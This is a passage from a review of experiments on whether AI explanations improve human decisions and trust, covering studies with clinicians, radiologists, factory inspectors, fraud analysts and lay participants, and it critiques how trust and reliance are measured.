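The original version of Cohen and colleagues' paper drew a much more negative conclusion from the visual puzzles. It argued that fluent explanations hide errors and that people do significantly better with probabilities. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, against 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. The paper reported p < .001 for differences in error correction, but that test included a simulated policy built from the probability group's answers. Its test statistic was also the same as the one for accuracy, which suggests the two were mixed up.

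In the revision, the overall test of error correction across the four groups with AI support gives p = .055. If the four kinds of support were equally good, differences at least this large would arise about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The test also doesn't compare 16.2% with 37.5% directly. In addition, the groups received advice from different models, on puzzles that the researchers had selected separately for each group. The revised paper concludes that the AI's answer helped on the puzzles, that adding to it brought no significant further gain, and that the best form of support depends on the task. Explanations may still hide errors, but the experiment no longer shows that they do.

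An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the more cautious reading. Twenty-seven students answered visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

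Trivia tournaments provide more favourable evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams, who worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers did not assign the explanations at random, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. An AI that cites the right clues may also be more likely to be right, and players who know the subject may recognise a good answer without any explanation.

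### Does checkability account for the pattern?

Many of these results fit Fok and Weld's account that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. For the logic questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a sentence or two about every option, so readers could compare the options and check each remark against the argument. For the visual puzzles, they asked only for the reasoning behind the best choice, and readers had to turn sentences about shapes back into a picture. In Marusich and colleagues' prediction tasks, no explanation could prove that a student would pass, and accuracy did not improve.

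Gor and colleagues give an example of a checkable explanation. Two AIs were asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but anyone who repeated the arithmetic could find the error.

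But people do not always check explanations when they can. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People still followed the wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. They were right 30% of the time, barely more than the 27% for people who saw the wrong answers with no explanation. Contradictions therefore removed the harm that the explanations did but added almost no benefit, though this finding is tentative because it rests on only three questions.

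The experts' explanations of the logic questions are a further difficulty, because they were also short texts about the same kind of argument, yet people who read them scored 17 points lower than people who read ChatGPT's. Perhaps the comments on every option explain the gap. ChatGPT may also have restated difficult questions in simpler English, which would help weak readers even if it gave them nothing to verify. The study may have included such readers, because the researchers required participants to know English well enough but did not test it.

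One experiment could settle much of this by giving everyone the same logic questions and the same AI answers, half of them wrong, with explanations of equal length. One group would read an explanation of only the recommended option, another would read an explanation of every option, and a third would read a plain restatement of the question. If explanations help by making answers easier to check, the second group should correct more of the wrong answers than the other two. If they help by using simpler English, the third group should do as well as the others. If they merely persuade, people who read them should follow more of the AI's answers than the third group does, whether those answers are right or wrong.

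## Testing explanations with professionals at work

Most of the experiments so far used students or paid online workers, who judged reviews, mazes and puzzles. The results may not apply to professionals, who know more about their cases and have settled habits, which may include ignoring software.

Studies of professionals differ in how closely they reproduce the job. In some, researchers plant mistakes in the test cases to control when the advice is wrong. Others use records from past work and the output of a working model. Field experiments, in which the decisions take effect, are the most realistic and by far the rarest.

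### Clinicians and planted mistakes

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made 17 choices, five without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. Eight of the recommendations were good and four were bad. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0), and clinicians were scored on the drugs they picked.

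Some recommendations came with a feature attribution that listed four points from the patient's history. Others came with experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients who cannot sleep. A placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Shown with the recommendation | Score when it was good | Score when it was bad |
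|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature attribution | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation and averaged 0.356 with recommendations. The advice as a whole did not improve their scores, although the simulated model would have scored 0.667 by itself.

Jacobs and colleagues report that clinicians given bad recommendations with feature attributions scored significantly lower than clinicians given no recommendation. Adding the attribution to a bad recommendation lowered the score from 0.298 to 0.262, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment therefore shows that bad recommendations did harm, but not that the attributions made the harm worse.

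The explanations also had little chance to affect decisions, because many clinicians ignored the advice. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable the advice was. The scoring is also debatable, because it measures agreement with five experts rather than whether patients would recover. The unaided average of 0.357 suggests that practising clinicians and the experts had quite different ideas of a good choice.

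Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw three cases with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. For the biased model, these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

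Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points (not 2.2, because the published figures are rounded), with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have increased the loss or reduced it by more than half, but they almost certainly did not eliminate it.

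A plausible reason is that the clinician herself had to notice that the coloured area was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unsound, and then diagnose the patient without being influenced by its answer.

Clinicians also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 people look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors and trainees. Everyone read every scan in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The annotations led people to reject fewer correct AI answers, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

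Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. This may be partly because the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which gave them four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. The headline figure in Yesil's summary, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), is an odds ratio of 1.84. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right on 80% of scans without AI (odds of 4) would be right on 88% with annotated advice (odds of 7.4). This figure does not show what the annotations added, because it compares annotated advice with no AI, and only for scans on which the AI was right.

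### Real images and working models

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. The model looks for recognised signs of melanoma, such as thick branching lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image. In three rounds, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

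The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless moles they diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2% in the first round to 72.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third. The last increase was not significant, and it may partly reflect practice because the rounds always came in that order. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that was also not significant. Their confidence in their own diagnoses still rose by about 12%.

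The average change was small, but individual clinicians changed more. With explanations, 52 improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. With about 15 images per clinician, much of this variation is probably luck. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, likewise reports that clinicians who estimated the stage of a pregnancy from images varied in how much they relied on the model and how well they performed.

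*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up with the same kind of explanation, did find a significant gain. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Each person judged 16 images, so the gain amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. In the first study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations, but the follow-up found no such link.

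Surgeons gained similarly little from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger gains from two experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. All participants saw a score from a working model, and about half also saw a heat map.

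| Professionals | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma (Chanda and colleagues) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | not tested | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |

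The studies measure accuracy in different ways, so the figures are only really comparable within a row. In the top three rows, the advice added between 2.9 and 6.1 points and the explanation between 0.8 and 1.5, which is similar to Haag's pooled results. The factory workers gained 7.7 points from the heat maps and the radiologists 4.7. Based on the statistics reported in the two studies, these gains are standardised mean differences of about 1.0 and 0.5, compared with Haag's average of 0.09.

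### What the factory's control group saw

The workers without heat maps saw photographs of the board and of a faultless one, along with a score between 0 and 100. The researchers had told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect, but 85 out of 100 still looks like a pass to someone spending five seconds on each board. The other workers saw the same score and a heat map, which put a patch of colour on the suspicious part.

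The heat map may have helped by explaining the score, by making the alarm harder to overlook, or by showing workers where to look. To separate these effects, the experiment would need one group that saw the words "suspected defect" instead of the number, and another that saw those words plus a plain box around the suspicious part. If workers did as well with the box as with the heat map, that would mean they needed to be shown where to look, but didn't need an explanation of the model's reasoning.

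The study also had no unaided group, so nobody can tell whether the workers who saw only the score were helped by it. They did much worse than the model alone, which reached 95.6%. Of the 26 workers with heat maps, 19 did better than the model, but this does not establish complementary performance, because they might have done as well unaided.

Senoner and colleagues report that workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong scores, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. The published rates imply that the model was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. In total, the 26 workers with heat maps accepted 4 of 130 wrong scores, and the 22 without accepted 15 of 110. The difference is significant in the researchers' test, but workers might have found five other mistakes easier or harder to see.

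The model was again wrong on five of the radiologists' images, but here heat maps had the opposite effect. Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those without. The group with heat maps still did better overall because it accepted more of the right answers, 82.1% instead of 72.4%. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to about 23%.

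A factory worker can check the coloured spot more easily than a radiologist can. The worker can compare it with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing, but the radiologist has no picture of the same chest without the lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, though the experiments also differed in the workers, the images and the quality of the model.

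The gain could be worth a lot to the factory. If workers inspected 10,000 boards, 100 of them defective, and made mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment, they would pass 18 bad boards and reject about 475 good ones without heat maps. With heat maps, they would pass 7 bad boards and reject about 40 good ones. However, 14% of the boards in the experiment were defective, a larger share than inspectors normally see, and people who rarely see a defect may stop expecting one.

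### Professionals and lay people on similar tasks

Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit boards to online workers, which allows an unusually direct check on whether such workers can stand in for professionals. The heat maps raised the online workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points for the factory staff, so a cheap online test would have predicted the benefit in the factory fairly well. Spotting a missing component probably takes little expertise when a complete board is shown alongside.

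Diagnosing skin disease does take expertise, and the results differed between lay people and doctors. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors, and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The written explanations made them more confident even when the AI was wrong. The doctors resisted wrong advice better and did best with the prediction alone.

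A hospital that relied on the lay results would therefore have bought explanations that did not help its doctors. But lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors listed the possible diagnoses for a skin condition, so some of the contrast may come from the task. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu draws the broader lesson that the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

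However, medical training does not reliably protect people from being misled by persuasive text. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with no explanation and others with one of three kinds. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI.

In a newer experiment, by contrast, one kind of explanation made radiologists more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave either a plain answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument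 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone and 7.2 points more often than those given the plain answer. Neither the plain answer nor the ranked list significantly improved accuracy over working alone.

The radiologists did not all get equally good advice, though. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when its answer came with step-by-step reasoning, on 15 when it gave the plain answer, and on 13 when it ranked five diagnoses (counting only the top one). The 7.2-point gain amounts to about one and a half cases per radiologist, and GPT-4 got one more case right with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain answer. Radiologists did not always follow its advice, so the better advice probably explains only part of the gain.

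The step-by-step texts were also three times as long as the plain answers, some of which contained brief reasons. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the texts and the time people took, the advantage of the step-by-step texts shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the effect, since explanations could help by making people read and think for longer. A cleaner experiment would show half of the radiologists full step-by-step answers and the other half only the final diagnoses from those same answers.

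### Fraud reviewers and a change of design

A test can be unrealistic even when the participants are professionals, as two studies of payment fraud show. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues asked fraud analysts to review real past transactions. The analysts saw either the transaction details alone, the details and a model's score, or the details, the score and a feature attribution. Each of the three attribution methods tested, which included LIME and SHAP, made analysts more accurate than the score without an attribution did. Analysts who saw only the transaction details were the most accurate and the slowest.

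Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the work in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), with a set-up closer to the analysts' real job that, for example, took account of the money at stake in each transaction. They found no evidence that any of the three methods helped the analysts more than the model's score alone.

The conclusion reversed even though the analysts' occupation, the type of data and the explanation methods stayed the same. Several features of the set-up changed at once, so we cannot tell from the two studies which simplification produced the earlier gain. The practical lesson for the lender is to test with its officers' actual screens, options and costs, even where a shortcut looks harmless.

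### When the decisions take effect

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many units of each product to send to each store. Some recommendations came from a model whose workings the employees could understand, and others from a model they could not understand. When employees felt very unsure about the right quantity, they accepted fewer recommendations from the model they could understand, and their decisions were worse.

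Interviews and observation suggested a reason. Employees who understood the readable model believed they could see where it had gone wrong, and were overconfident in correcting it. They could not look for errors in this way with the unreadable model. They were also willing to accept it because they knew that colleagues who understood the business had helped develop it.

In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights corrected a bad price prediction too little, while people at the fashion company who understood the model corrected good recommendations too much. Being able to read a model evidently does not always change reliance in the same direction. However, the company's experiment compared two different models, so it did not measure the effect of adding an explanation to the same recommendation.

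It is also the only field experiment described here. All the clinicians, inspectors and fraud analysts above worked on stored or invented cases, and their decisions affected no patients or customers. In medical imaging, the 2026 review rated only eight papers, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. Of these, a few studied systems that were in use. The one it calls the most rigorous tested 118 people who were not medical experts.

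Working conditions could change the results in ways a reader study cannot show. Yesil points to interruptions, tiredness and legal liability. A radiologist who might be sued has a reason to agree with an AI that flags a lesion, whatever the heat map shows, and an explanation kept on file could strengthen or weaken that reason.

Field experiments are hard to run partly because outcomes can take a long time to appear or never be observed. A shop can tell from its sales within weeks whether it received too much stock, but a lender may wait months or years to see which borrowers default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If explanations led loan officers to refuse more people, the default rate among approved loans could fall even though many of the extra refusals were mistakes.

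The lender could address this by approving a small random share of the applications that officers wanted to refuse and accepting the losses. It could also start by measuring how long officers take and how often they overrule the model, since it can measure both immediately. It couldn't judge from either measure whether the decisions were better, but a large change in either would be a reason to investigate before extending the explanations to every branch.

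### Developers

For a long time, the people who used explanations inside companies were mostly those who built the models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in a model, and few reached the people affected by its decisions. A rough explanation may be enough for engineers because they can test a suspicion by changing the data and running the model again, which a loan applicant cannot do.

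People with technical training can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, one of them based on SHAP, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

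These two studies are more than six years old, and the tools have changed since, but the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the preference for feature attribution has lasted. If the lender's own data scientists misread an attribution, they may approve a model that penalises applicants for a data-entry error. Every officer will then see results affected by that error, along with a plausible explanation for them. The lender could check for this cheaply by planting known faults in a few models, giving the explanation tool to half of its data scientists, and counting how many faults each half finds.

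## Measuring trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it or infer it from behaviour, whereas they can score accuracy and reliance against the right answers. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A loan officer who has to answer for defaults is in that position, but online participants paid a flat fee are not, so their answers may reflect little more than a first impression.

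### Questionnaires and behaviour

A trust questionnaire lists statements such as "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", and people mark how much they agree with each, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The researcher then adds up or averages the answers. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed in 2000 for automated systems.

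A single trust score can hide differences between people's attitudes. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes two earlier checks of the same questionnaire, which found that trust and distrust were separate attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale. Suppose a questionnaire has equal numbers of trusting and suspicious statements, and the researcher reverses the scores for the suspicious ones before averaging. An officer who marks 6 out of 7 for both kinds gets an average of 4, the same as an officer who has no opinion and marks 4 throughout.

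Other researchers infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people accept the advice. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two experiments that both claimed to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the model's answer about hotel reviews, and found that heat maps increased trust. Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that showing its inner workings improved understanding but did not change trust. The first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude, so their results need not conflict. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that confusing the two may explain why the literature on trust is so inconsistent. This is plausible, but their position paper does not test it.

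People are more likely to rely on a system they trust, but their workload, their self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A loan officer might follow a model she distrusts because her manager demands a written reason for every override. Another might check every file despite trusting the model, because she would be blamed for a default.

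Raees and Papangelis add that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 20 collected ratings alongside behaviour. The most common rating, used in eight papers, was people's confidence in their own decisions, which is different from trust in the system. Five papers used a trust-in-automation questionnaire, and four measured perceived trust in other ways.

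Studies should measure both reliance and stated trust, and report each under its own name. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it, but called both trust.

### The correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their analysis. It is weak by the thresholds they quote, which put anything from 0.1 to 0.3 in the lowest band.

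The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. Chance does not explain about 78% of the variation between the studies' results. The true correlations had a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true correlation in a further study would probably fall between about 0.01 and 0.37. The link between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost nothing in some settings to nearly twice the average in others.

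A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis required studies to report statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers calculate for questionnaires, so many of the 90 studies were probably surveys in which the same people rated both the system's explainability and their trust in it. People who like an app may rate it highly on both, and people who already trust it may be less critical of its explanations. Only an experiment that assigns explanations at random can rule out these possibilities, and the pooled figure does not separate experiments from surveys.

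The pooling itself has problems. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, and they do not explain how they got a correlation from those. Their definition of trust also covers both trust that people form after seeing all the relevant facts and trust that a company instils by showing them selected ones. A correlation of 0.196 could therefore come from people learning to trust good systems, being misled into trusting bad ones, or both.

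### Trust that a system deserves

Higher trust is a good result only if the system deserves it. Suppose a lender tests explanations on two models, one reliable and one unreliable, and its officers rate their trust from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable model | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |
| Unreliable model | 3.5 | 4.6 | +1.1 |
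| Average | 4.0 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| Gap between the models | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With explanations, the officers' average trust rises by almost a full point, but they become worse at telling the two models apart. They trust the unreliable model slightly more than they trusted the reliable one without explanations. Reporting only the average would make the explanations look like a success.

An experiment with only the reliable model would have found a welcome gain of 0.7, and one with only the unreliable model a worrying gain of 1.1. Neither could have shown that the gap in trust between the two models shrank. To measure that, the lender needs a crossed design, which combines each level of one factor with each level of the other. Here that means four groups of officers, who use either the reliable or the unreliable model, with or without explanations. The key result is the change in the gap,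 (5.2 − 4.6) − (4.5 − 3.5) = −0.4. If explanations helped officers place their trust well, this number would be positive.

The change in the gap is much harder to detect than the change in the average, because the chance errors in four group averages all add to its uncertainty. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the lender wants the usual 80% power.

1. With *n* officers per group, the average effect of explanations has a standard error of 1.2/√*n*. The change in the gap has a standard error twice as large, 2.4/√*n*.
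2. As in the earlier sample-size calculation, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors.
3. For the average effect of 0.9, √*n* = 2.8 × 1.2/0.9, so *n* is about 14.
4. For the change of 0.4 in the gap, √*n* = 2.8 × 2.4/0.4, so *n* is about 282.

An experiment needs about 60 officers to show that explanations raise trust, but more than 1,100 to show that they narrow the gap in trust between a good model and a bad one. A small crossed experiment will therefore tend to detect the rise but find "no significant interaction", which readers may wrongly take to mean that the explanations were harmless.

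The officers also need some way to learn how good each model is, such as feedback on a series of past loans. Otherwise the groups without explanations have no reason to trust one model more than the other. Both models should be explained by the same method, since the lender wants to know what that method does when the model is bad. The scale must also leave room for trust ratings to rise or fall. If trust in the reliable model started at 6.6 out of 7, it could rise by only 0.4, and the gap between the models might shrink merely because the officers couldn't rate the reliable one any higher.

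Even a perfect crossed experiment can't show what trust rating a model deserves, because no rule converts 80% accuracy into a rating out of 7. It is also useful to ask the loan officer how many of the next 100 loans they expect the model to get right, because the lender can compare that answer directly with the actual number.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) measured how accurate people thought an image classifier was. People underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. Explanations can therefore reduce trust in a good system as well as increase trust in a bad one.

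### Explanations with no content

In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said she had to make copies, which gave them no new information.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because the algorithm needed them.

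| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median answer to that item, out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. The difference between 2 and 9 people is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 4 salads could be.

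The empty explanations may have had some content, however. One told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is worthless, but the explanation also promised the best result, which the group without explanations was never told. All four people who chose the salad in the empty-explanation group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

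Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group with empty explanations. In the lender's crossed design, this would mean six groups instead of four. The lender could then compare empty explanations with none to measure the effect of being given something that looks like a reason, and real explanations with empty ones to measure what the content adds. If the real ones raised trust in both models by no more than the empty ones did, the lender would be paying for content that didn't increase trust.

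Empty explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those shown plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those shown no explanation. People tended to go with their own intuition, which may be stronger for songs than for calories.

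Information can also be true and detailed but useless for judging a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with its help. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. Another also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates.

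The information on the screens was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. Average scores on the trust questionnaire were 16.8 among people who saw the least information and 25.3 among those who saw the most. Those who saw the most also followed 89.3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. A model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been 94.8% accurate, so the accuracy figure of 93.7% was less impressive than it sounded.

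Correll and colleagues tested only a bad model, so their experiment shows that undeserved trust rose, but not how the gap between trust in good and bad models changed. The same charts might have raised trust in a good model even more.

### When more information lowers trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran an experiment in a real online course, where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh or careless graders. He randomly assigned 103 students to see their final grade alone, the grade with a paragraph on how the algorithm worked, or the grade with the paragraph and the original grades from their peers. Average trust, from 0 to 6, depended on whether the grade was clearly lower than the one the student had given herself:

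| Shown with the grade | Lower than expected | About as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the algorithm worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Overall, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust. Kizilcec concludes that among disappointed students, explaining the procedure restored trust, but showing the raw grades reduced it again, perhaps by drawing attention back to the bad result.

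The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with the others at each level of information, but did not directly test the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. Each figure comes from fewer than about 20 people, so the rise could be due to chance. The gap also closed partly because trust among the other students was lower with the explanation, at 3.70 instead of 4.18. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well students understood the grading, and an explanation can improve understanding without changing trust.

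The experiment also can't show whether the disappointed students were right to regain their trust, because Kizilcec didn't check whose grades were accurate. An explanation should raise a student's trust in the system if the grade was fair, but perhaps not if it was unfair.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also found that full explanations can backfire. In its experiment with software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the agent did one thing rather than a particular alternative, produced higher trust than full ones. The system was trustworthy, so the drop in trust was unwarranted. The length or complexity of the full explanations may have caused it, but the experiment did not test that.

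### Explanations that mislead

In the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani described earlier, leaving race and gender out of the explanation raised trust far more than citing jail terms and missed court dates did. Besides the version that omitted only race and gender, they tested one that omitted all four facts. Of the law students who saw it, 70% would have trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with 10% when the explanation mentioned all four. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent them from misleading the students.

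Six more students could ask how the model treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but letting users choose the questions makes it harder for whoever wrote the explanation to steer them away from a fault.

Banovic, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Being Trustworthy is Not Enough*, likewise warn that an untrustworthy system can deceive users into trusting it. If a lender let its officers try two products and bought the one they trusted more, it could end up with the worse model because that product was more persuasive.

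### The case for raising trust

Supporters of explanations can reply that people have to use a good system to benefit from it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes that trustworthiness alone does not seem to be enough to earn a system high trust, and Scharowski and colleagues note that people tend to reject automation they distrust. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment ignored many good recommendations. In the invented example, the rise from 4.5 to 5.2 for the reliable model could persuade officers to start using it.

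The reply is strongest when a lender has already tested its models and kept the unreliable ones out. Its officers would then encounter only the case in the first row of the table, and the shrinking gap would do little harm until the model deteriorated. The reply is weakest when the officers themselves are supposed to notice a bad model, because the gap is then what protects borrowers.

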